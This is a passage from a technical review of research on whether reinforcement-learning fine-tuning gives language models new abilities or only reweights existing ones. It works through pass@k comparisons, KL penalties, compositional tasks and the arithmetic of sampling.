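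A direction can also affect a model's behaviour without closely matching any single dictionary feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate method to derive directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with all 131,072 features their crosscoder had learned for that model. The closest matches had cosine similarities of only 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. Adding the sycophancy direction still made the model sycophantic.

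Such a direction might be a feature that the dictionary missed or a mixture of features it contains. An equal mixture of n perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each of them, so a best match of 0.38 is consistent with a mixture of about seven features, and 0.26 with about fifteen. The same ambiguity affects any direction that appears after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes seven old features active together for the first time, a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model's activations may well give the combination its own entry. Whether that counts as a new feature depends on whether later layers process the combination as a unit, which comparing directions can't show.

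## Controlled experiments in which the pre-training is known

Developers rarely publish their base models' pre-training text, even when they publish the weights. If a fine-tuned model does something that its base model never did in tests, outsiders can't check whether pre-training covered it. *Echo Chamber* (2025) attributes spurious conclusions about models' abilities to this missing information.

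Controlled experiments reduce uncertainty about pre-training in one of two ways. Some researchers pre-train a small model from scratch on data they chose or generated, so they know what it was trained on. Others take a public model and invent a task that no existing text could contain. The task is new to the model, but many of its components may have appeared in the pre-training data.

### A thin wrapper over a surviving skill

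In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked about the letter *a* and 0.1% about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. A model can get every such string right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

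The fine-tuned models seem to have done roughly that. They counted *b* well only on test strings where the same relation held. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count *a* again and got worse at the new task. A linear readout could still recover the count of *a* from the fine-tuned models' activations. The researchers call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change on top of a skill that survives.

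The old skill also returned quickly with retraining. After 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning, models that had seen plenty of examples with *b* in pre-training needed only 100 to 1,000 iterations of retraining to count *a* perfectly again. The version with very few such examples, where the wrapper formed, needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* instead of *a* in pre-training needed 4,500, and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. The surviving skill therefore saved only about a third of the retraining where the wrapper was clearest.

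A similar test used models that write simple short stories. Jain and colleagues tried to train away plot twists with several methods, some of which left twists in at least half of the stories. The fairest comparison is between the two runs that cut twists to 12% of stories and a control model that had seen no twists in pre-training but also wrote them in 12%. After 30 iterations of retraining, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 iterations, the rates were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control.

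These results don't establish that fine-tuning adds nothing, because a model can keep an old skill while learning a new one. When pre-training included more examples with *b*, the fine-tuned models learned to count *b* on strings of any kind, although they had not been good at it before. The wrapper formed when the model knew little about *b* and the data allowed a shortcut through *a*. The fine-tuning was supervised and used a learning rate that was a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate. The higher of these rates could change the underlying computation when there was no shortcut.

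### What pre-training has to supply

*Echo Chamber* describes models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on general mathematical text mixed with varying proportions of question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one of the distinct kinds of solution the models had learned to write, and the others collapsed. Training on GSM8K's word problems also improved results on harder problems from the MATH dataset and, to a lesser extent, on AIME. Amplification on easy problems can therefore raise scores on problems outside the training set.

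The KL-penalised optimum doesn't predict the collapse. Suppose a model uses two formats equally often and succeeds 30% of the time with one and 20% with the other. With a reward of 1 for success, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so at a small β the formats end up with shares of about 60% and 40%. If one format takes over almost completely, the cause must be something in the training process, such as the self-reinforcing updates Tomihari described.

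*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments by a group at Carnegie Mellon University that controlled all three stages of training, with mid-training falling between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The models could apply their reasoning to rare contexts only if pre-training had included some exposure to those contexts, though a small amount was enough. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

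### Why long solutions fail

Many of the disputed skills involve several steps, and the success rates of the steps multiply. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution is right 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. At 95% per step it is right about 60% of the time. Raising one step from 50% to 95% takes at least

0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49 nats,

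so ten steps take about 5 nats.

| Number of steps | All correct, at 50% each | All correct, at 95% each | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 2.5 nats |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 4.9 nats |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 36% | 9.9 nats |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 21% | 14.8 nats |

A KL penalty might hardly restrain this kind of improvement if the training problems are short. Suppose training uses only one-step problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. If the model initially gets a step right 50% of the time, the optimal policy still gets it right 95% of the time when β is as high as 0.34, and the drift on each training response is only 0.49 nats. If the improvement carries over to 30-step problems, the drift on those is nearly 15 nats, but the penalty doesn't apply to it because those problems aren't in the training set.

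Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call the collapse of success rates in long solutions the "multiplicative barrier". In their example, raising the success rate on each step from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to 16.8% (0.7⁵). By the formula above, this takes about 1.7 nats. They count a problem as beyond a model if it gets no right answer in 128 samples, and as within its ability if it succeeds at least 12.5% of the time. On this account, reinforcement learning only amplifies existing skills on single steps, but the result is a new capability on whole problems.

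The experiment used problems generated in four algebraic systems with invented notation. In one system, a state consists of three letters, and combining two states adds the letters position by position, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z, so combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters were trained for 100 steps on 12,800 single-operation problems, with no KL penalty in the loss. The test set had 800 problems with two to five operations each.

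Of the test problems that the original models never solved in 128 samples, 22.6% crossed the 12.5% threshold after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. Success on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on individual steps, at 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made some models, especially the Llama and Gemma models, worse at some single operations they had previously done well. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to an objective that rewards only the average.

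The threshold for "beyond a model" is loose, however. A problem with a true success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of producing at least one right answer in 128 samples and a 91% chance in 1,000. Some of the unlocked problems may therefore have been solvable with a modest number of samples. The average reward on the single-operation training problems also started near zero, so training must have done more than improve steps the models could already do reliably. Part of the early rise may have come from learning the required answer format, since the evaluation accepted only exact matches.

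### Chaining as a skill of its own

When we multiply success rates, we assume that a model which can do each step will also do the steps in the right order and pass each result to the next. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model has to learn this separately. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of functions that transform strings, with uninformative names such as "func_16". In the first stage, the model saw each function's definition and learned to predict its output. In the second, it had to apply the functions without seeing their definitions. Level 1 problems applied one function, Level 2 problems applied one function to the output of another, and higher levels nested more functions.

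Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Level 1 problems, which use single functions, made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. When the training included Level 2 problems, which combine functions, the model also improved on deeper combinations that it had never practised. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to combined problems didn't produce this generalisation. The Hugging Face collection for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* lists 500,000 training problems each for Level 1 and Level 2, so a shortage of single-function examples probably doesn't explain why Level 1 training didn't teach the model to combine functions.

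An independent walk-through with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the gap between the models before and after reinforcement learning closed as the number of samples grew at Level 1 and, to a lesser extent, at Level 2. From Level 3 upwards, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept a large lead. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills.

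Yuan and colleagues controlled which string functions the model was taught, but not what it had already learned about nesting. Llama-3.1-8B had surely been trained on a lot of code with nested function calls, so the later training may have extended a pattern the model already had to new functions. This might explain why *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its problems chained together calculations in a finite field, and reinforcement learning used chains of three to five calculations. Reinforcement learning helped substantially when the preceding supervised stage had included chains of two, but had no effect when that stage had covered only individual calculations.

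Other results mostly support the view that training on separate skills isn't enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) separates skills from their composition in its design, using 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and 10 "routing" mechanisms. Reinforcement learning improved performance on unseen compositions of various depths.

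Wang, Li and colleagues improved performance on longer problems by training on single operations alone. Such training was not enough in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, possibly because their problems require the model to recall different functions and apply them in the right order, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues' longer problems repeat the same operation.

The arrangement of the steps matters too. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations and tracked which tree shapes the model learned. After reinforcement learning, the model generalised to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes absent from training. But it learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable on expressions that branch to the right, such as a − (b × (c +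 d)). Both examples have three operations, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. Expressions that branch to the right may be harder because a model writing from left to right has to write *a* before it has worked out the rest.

### From no successes to nearly all

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the largest change in any of these experiments. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. Some instructions remove the first colour from the tape and branch according to what it was, and others add a colour to the end. The prompt explains the language. In the family of problems they studied most, the model must write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as GGRBB.

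Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs failed, as the sampling limit predicts. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. This partial reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

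The partial reward had changed the model enough to make a second stage possible. When Sun and colleagues switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model wrote about 345,000 programs during that plateau, at 768 per step. The trained model solved the test problems that the original model had never solved. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model went through a similar plateau and sudden rise on the same problems.

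Practice on a related family of easier problems could replace the partial reward. After some basic puzzles, one group of models practised recognising more general patterns, and another practised puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits. The two families were about equally difficult, but only the pattern-recognition practice led to success on the target problems. Partial rewards were not enough for a harder family called PREPEND, where the share of test cases passed rose a little but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

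These runs had no KL penalty. Going from a success rate below 0.023% to near certainty takes a KL divergence of at least about 8.4 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would therefore have cancelled at least 0.84 of the reward of 1 for a correct program, leaving the change barely worthwhile at best.

Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles require strategies quite unlike those of ordinary programming. But they also compare the game to building finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science, and a program that searches a tape for GGRBB is a simple automaton. The model may therefore have known the idea from pre-training and learned during reinforcement learning how to express it in an unfamiliar language. Recombining existing knowledge in this way would still be a substantial achievement for a model that had failed 12,800 times.

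The researchers also tested how well the training transferred to other problems, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model for 300 steps on 6,000 problems from six families, such as rotating containers or gravity. On problems that combined two families, the model's success rate rose from almost zero before training to between 60% and 70%. On problems that called for a different approach, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path, its success rate stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills was easier here than in *OMEGA* because a program can merge two simulation modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

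### A penalty at the decisive tokens

A KL penalty can slow learning even when the model already succeeds fairly often. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out its working in a fixed format. They then used reinforcement learning to extend the model to eight digits. Many of its errors on longer numbers came at a few points where it had to copy one more digit than it had been trained on and tended to treat the number as shorter. The model was also least certain at these critical tokens.

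The standard penalty penalises changes at critical tokens just as it does elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty on each token by the original model's certainty (from 0 to 1) raised to the power of 150. A certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86, so ordinary tokens keep most of their penalty. A certainty of 0.87, roughly what the paper's figures imply for critical tokens, gives a weight below one in a billion. With this change, the model learned the right choices at critical tokens and kept making them, whereas under the standard penalty the probabilities often fell back towards their original values.

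The standard penalty in this comparison was unusually strong, with a KL coefficient of 5 for a reward of at most 1. If it applied to whole responses, the optimal policy would raise a success rate of 49% to only about 54%. The modified penalty had a clear advantage in the main experiment, but in a test of different exponents the advantage was slight and the margins of error were wide.

The original model already solved 49% of problems with two eight-digit numbers, and 69% when the lengths varied. Vassoyan and colleagues were therefore making an existing ability more reliable, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty prevents new abilities. The result is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that a small number of tokens can account for most of the improvement from training.

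### Whether a composed skill is new

The ten-step problem starts from a success rate of about 0.1%, like the mathematics problem that the base model solved once in a thousand tries. An ordinary user would probably not have seen a solution before the training, but enough samples would have produced one. For a 30-step problem that goes from one in a billion to one in five, no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have found a solution. The same improvement at each step therefore counts as elicitation for the shorter problem and as capability creation for the longer one.

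A search that checks each step would solve even the 30-step problem in about 60 tries, so by Li and Liu's definition it was accessible from the start. But in the Manufactoria experiments, the available checker reported only how many test cases a finished program had passed, and the model needed several hundred training steps to turn that information into a correct program. Only a very large budget would include a search of that size.

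Success rates can't show whether a model forms new features when it learns to compose functions. If training only makes each step more reliable, the model may not need any. If the model learns to chain functions, it may need a feature that marks an intermediate result as the next input, which it might build from scratch or reuse from its experience with code. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to look for that feature before and after training, in a model whose pre-training is known to have contained no nested calls.

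### From toy tasks to ordinary models

New skills appeared in these experiments when the model already had the component skills and training gave it some route to a first success. The route could be a partial reward, practice on a closely related family of problems, or composed problems short enough for the model to solve occasionally. The Manufactoria puzzles required long training, but 100 steps were enough for the algebraic systems. The two studies that began with problems the model had never solved in 128 samples, by Sun and colleagues and by Wang, Li and colleagues, did not include a KL penalty in the loss, so they provide little evidence about training under a tight one.

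*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence that training on composed problems helps with ordinary mathematics. It joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. After training on pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three was 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But if success on each problem in a chain is independent, an increase in accuracy from 74% to 89% per problem would explain the smaller model's entire improvement. The models could therefore be solving individual problems more reliably, chaining them better, or both.

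Small synthetic tasks probably exaggerate some effects and understate others. Their answers can be checked quickly and exactly, unlike those of many real tasks, so partial rewards are easier to provide. But an 85-million-parameter model trained only on addition has very little to recombine, whereas a large public model has been trained on code, proofs and textbooks on almost every subject. The large model is much more likely to have the necessary components already, which should make composition more common but also makes it harder to prove that any particular result is new. Researchers who run reinforcement learning for much longer on public models, as in ProRL, face this problem on every benchmark.

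## Benchmark comparisons of base models and their trained versions

Most researchers who study public models compare them before and after reinforcement learning. They sample both versions many times on the same problems, average pass@k over the problems, and plot the result against k. The trained model usually leads at k = 1, and the base model catches up as k grows. If the base model overtakes the trained one, researchers often conclude that training only reweighted solutions the base model could already produce.

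Even on a benchmark of two problems, a trained model can score higher than its base model at pass@1 but lower at pass@256. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but at k = 256 the base model averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

The KL-penalised optimum raises the odds of success on every problem, so it wouldn't produce a crossing. A crossing therefore shows that training made some correct solutions rarer. Training may still have helped on other problems, because the average can fall while some of the problems in it improve.

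### Where the base model overtakes

The best-known comparison is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models led when k, the number of samples counted per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for strong results on AIME 2024 initially led their base models on that benchmark by nearly 30 points, but fell behind as k increased. Results for code and for problems with images followed the same pattern.

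Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH. They tested Qwen2.5-7B as training went on, using 821 other problems from the same set and 500 from the MATH dataset (MATH500):

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
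| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by only 0.8 points, or about seven test problems. Of the six algorithms compared, three finished slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the test problems, and all six did so on MATH500. Pass@256 fell clearly between steps 150 and 450, while pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and it did much better on those than on the test problems. Overfitting may therefore account for part of the narrowing.

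Yue and colleagues found one kind of training, distillation, that raised the whole pass@k curve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, scored clearly above its base model at every k they tested. So pass@k can reveal an expansion in the problems a model can solve, and supervised fine-tuning can produce one if the examples come from outside the model.

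### Which problems change hands

Lists of solved problems are more informative than averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For code, Yue and colleagues list results for about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. A program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck, so the new success probably reflects a working solution. The starting model may still have been able to solve that problem with more samples.

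*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared base and trained models across many benchmarks and found that, overall, more questions lost a verified success after training than gained one at the sampling budgets used. Some trained models became less certain about individual tokens while their final answers became more concentrated, so a model can vary its wording more and still try fewer distinct answers. Yue and colleagues tested whether lower randomness explained the losses by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

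Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They took 16 solutions from each model to each of two AIME problems and measured their perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) under the base model. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own solutions.

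That test covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 10% to each of ten decisive tokens in a 1,000-token solution. If it were certain of those ten tokens instead, the solution's perplexity would be only about 2% lower, but its probability would be ten billion times higher. Meng and colleagues found that replacing a few tokens changed whether a solution succeeded, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

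### What a zero in 256 samples can show

At k = 256, a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on a problem has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. A model that fails on all 256 samples may therefore still be likely to solve the problem within 5,000. The 256 failures show with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.2%.

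The same arithmetic creates false gains and losses. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any one try, it will solve about 226 of them in a first round of 256 samples per problem. In a second round, with no training in between, it will solve about 175 of the 774 it had failed and fail about 175 of the 226 it had solved. Someone who counted only the gains would conclude that 23% of the unsolved problems had become solvable.

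If training changed nothing, chance gains and losses would be equal on average, so the difference between them is better evidence of a change than either count alone. The excess of losses that Wu and colleagues report is therefore hard to attribute to sampling noise. Showing that a particular problem became solvable requires repeated successes after training, and preferably many more samples from the base model.

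### Problems that became solvable

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues tracked both counts through one training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 140 steps, or roughly 20 passes through the data, with no KL penalty. On three benchmarks outside the training set, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 samples per problem.

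After two passes, the model solved 70 of these 265 problems at least once. That is 26%, close to the 23% that resampling gave in the imaginary example, so the count alone proves little. Of the 70, 27 had at least two correct samples and three had at least five. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and the two evaluations together contain five correct samples, all five fall in the later one about 3% of the time. Three such cases would be expected by chance only if about 100 problems each had roughly five correct samples across the two evaluations. By the end of training, 38 of the 265 were solvable, and one of them had at least ten correct samples. If its success rate hadn't changed, the chance of all of them falling in the later evaluation would be less than one in a thousand.

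By the end of training, the model failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved at least once, 114 more than it had newly solved. Suqin Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR does let a model solve new problems but makes it fail a larger number that it could solve before, so the average hides the gains. The net loss is clearly real. There is good evidence that a few of the gains are real too, but their number is uncertain, and the base model might have solved any of those problems with several thousand samples.

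They attribute the losses to what they call overtraining. Each problem gets eight rollouts per training pass. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and a model with that rate has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model happens to sample. On the two larger benchmarks outside the training set, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth training pass and the twentieth, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

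This account treats each problem separately, but training on one problem can make another solvable. The gains that Suqin Yuan and colleagues found must have arisen this way, because none of the 265 problems was in the training set. Training on problems the model already solves may therefore do more to help it solve new ones than their argument implies.

When Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In this version, every failed rollout received a reward of −1, so the updates only pushed down wrong attempts. The earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1% shows why this might help. A unit push against the most likely token lowers it to about 57% and raises the other two to about 42% and 1.1%. However, the model could already solve many of these problems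 given more samples. A problem with a 99% chance of being solved within 256 samples still produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time.

They then built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Ordinary training with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, lowered pass@256 by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on Minerva. The new method removed these losses, but it only matched the base model on OlympiadBench and beat it by 0.2 points on Minerva. On AIME 2025 it gained 10 points, or three problems out of 30. If lost diversity had been hiding large gains, preserving diversity should have revealed more than this, unless the method also suppressed the updates that would have produced those gains.

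### Why rare solutions disappear

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can still solve with repeated sampling. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct solution. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so these groups give no signal. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the weights that all problems share, and may make the rare solution even rarer before training can reinforce it.

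The prediction is plausible, and Suqin Yuan and colleagues' figures fit it. The base model had solved 120 of their 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 samples. Some of those 120 losses will be sampling noise, but the other 32, which the base model had solved more often, are harder to explain that way.

Zhou also reports supporting experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, trained by GRPO for 1,000 steps without a KL penalty. These results can't be relied on as independent evidence until someone explains or reproduces them. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the first decimal place, on both benchmarks and at k = 1 and k = 256, even though Yue and colleagues' model had trained for only 150 steps, with half as many problems per step. Zhou's figures for lost problems are also inconsistent, because training lost an average of 654 problems in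 the group that the base model rarely solves but only 201 in the whole set, which includes that group.

### A few solutions from a teacher

If eight failed attempts at a problem give no training signal, developers can supply a successful solution from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this in three rounds for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). In each round, they sampled the current model 256 times per training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then applied GRPO to problems chosen to include both reachable and unreached ones.

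Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models across the five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the trained models solved 226. That leaves 312, but the paper reports 350 unsolved problems after training, so the trained models must have failed 38 that the base models had solved. The gains far outnumber the losses, whereas Suqin Yuan and colleagues found more losses than gains.

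This doesn't show what reinforcement learning can add by itself, because each model learned from 60 to 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds. Cai and colleagues compare the result with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with a model that only imitated the same solutions. The paper describes the teacher's part as a small bridge, which is fair given the amount of data, but a few dozen solutions can teach a model a new method, or teach it to finish its solutions and present the answer properly.

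Some of the starting scores suggest that the way answers were presented affected the results. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 at k = 1, whereas the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. Many of the DeepSeek model's solutions were probably cut off before they finished or failed the answer check. The count of 226 is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports 86 problems unsolved by the starting model, but its percentages imply 53.

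The effect of ordinary RLVR also varied widely between models. For Qwen3-8B, RLVR raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks, by as much as 24 points on AIME 2025, and did better than the curriculum on two. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered pass@256 on all three, by 18 points on MATH500. An average near zero can therefore hide large effects in both directions, and a finding from one model family may not hold for another.

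### Right answers without right reasoning

Sampling many times also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve 23% of the problems with 256 tries and 64% with 1,024. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that gives many different answers may get more right by chance than a trained model that keeps repeating the same one.

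In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) responded to the pass@k results by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. Cai and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that RLVR encourages correct reasoning when the measure takes the solution itself into account.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a problem in 2% of samples, but with valid reasoning in only 0.1%. After training, it gives the right answer in 1.5% of samples, always with valid reasoning. Scored on answers alone, pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 97.9%. If valid reasoning is also required, it rises from 23% to 97.9%. The ordinary measure would show a slight narrowing even though the model had learned to solve the problem properly.

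To check whether lucky guesses explained the results, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples, the base model had reached the right answer on 25 and produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model had produced a valid solution for 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems whose answers the model could guess without working. They then found valid reasoning from the base model on five of six hard problems, leaving out a seventh as unclear, and from the trained model on four of six. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain most of the base model's success on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

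Scoring the reasoning can also mislead at large k, because a judge that seems accurate on single solutions may still wrongly approve at least one of many. If a base model guesses the right answer in 10% of samples and an automatic judge wrongly approves 5% of those solutions, 0.5% of all samples are false successes. With 256 samples, the model would then pass 72% of the time without once reasoning correctly. Code with thorough tests largely avoids this problem, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there as in mathematics.

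### Gains from uninformative rewards

Gains at k = 1 can also be misleading, because they do not always reflect a new ability. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that improved even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Chance imbalances in the updates can still make the model favour its most likely answer more strongly, which raises accuracy if that answer is usually right.

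For the models that improved when trained with random rewards, the result is strong evidence of elicitation, but correct rewards may still add something more. Comparing two runs on the same model, one with correct rewards and one with random ones, can test this, since only the difference between them can come from the information the rewards carry about the answers.

Suqin Yuan and colleagues suggest that part of the gain in short runs comes from learning to present answers in the format the checker accepts. The usual mathematics checker looks for the final answer in a marked box. When they counted a solution as correct if any boxed expression in it was right, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Results from two other papers also fit this explanation. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% at k = 1 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 17.7% in Cai and colleagues', but 96.2% and 94.1%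 at k = 256. Since the model and problems were the same, the 17-point difference at k = 1 presumably comes from the prompt, the length limit or the checking. Such differences matter much less at k = 256, because only one of the 256 answers has to pass the check.

### Whether the penalty or the length explains the disagreement

The experiments differ in how long the models trained and in how the researchers restrained them. Counting steps gives a poor idea of length, because the number of rollouts per step varies:

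| Experiments | Starting model | KL penalty | Length of training | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, own runs | Qwen2.5-7B | none (β = 0.001 in one test) | up to 450 steps | 0.5 million |
| Suqin Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 140 steps | 1.1 million |
| Cai and colleagues | five models | not stated | three rounds | not stated |
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B | none (β = 0.035 in one test) | 1,000 steps | 2 million |

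None of the main runs is known to have used a KL penalty, so these comparisons provide little evidence about training under a tight one. Yue and colleagues tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so it didn't preserve rare solutions. But this penalty was extremely weak. If it applied to whole responses, raising an event's probability from 1 in 256 to 1 would add about 5.5 nats of KL divergence and reduce a reward of 1 by only 0.0055. Zhou reports that a stronger penalty, with a coefficient of 0.035, slightly improved pass@256, but that result has the same problems as the rest of the paper.

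Even a tight penalty restrains a model much less if developers replace the reference model during the run. Suppose they do this once, halfway through, and that each half reaches its optimum. The first half multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation, and the second half does so again. The result is proportional to

p₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty half as strong. At β = 0.1, a success rate of one in a million would reach 2.2% after the first half and 99.8% after the second. A KL figure measured against the latest reference model would miss the movement in the first half.

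Studies disagree more directly about the effect of training length. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training exploits what the model already does well and may narrow the range of problems it can solve, while prolonged training explores and can extend that range. Results from Yue and colleagues and from Suqin Yuan and colleagues show the opposite order, with few losses or some gains early on and growing losses later. Both accounts could hold if the later expansion needs much longer runs than those in the two studies. In Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiments, for example, success appeared only after about 450 steps of almost no progress.

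*ProRL* (2025) is the best-known case for prolonged training. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. Four of its authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which presents evidence of a net shrinkage in what a model can solve. Using a stricter crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found no feature unique to a model from this line of prolonged training, but a model can gain new behaviour without new features.

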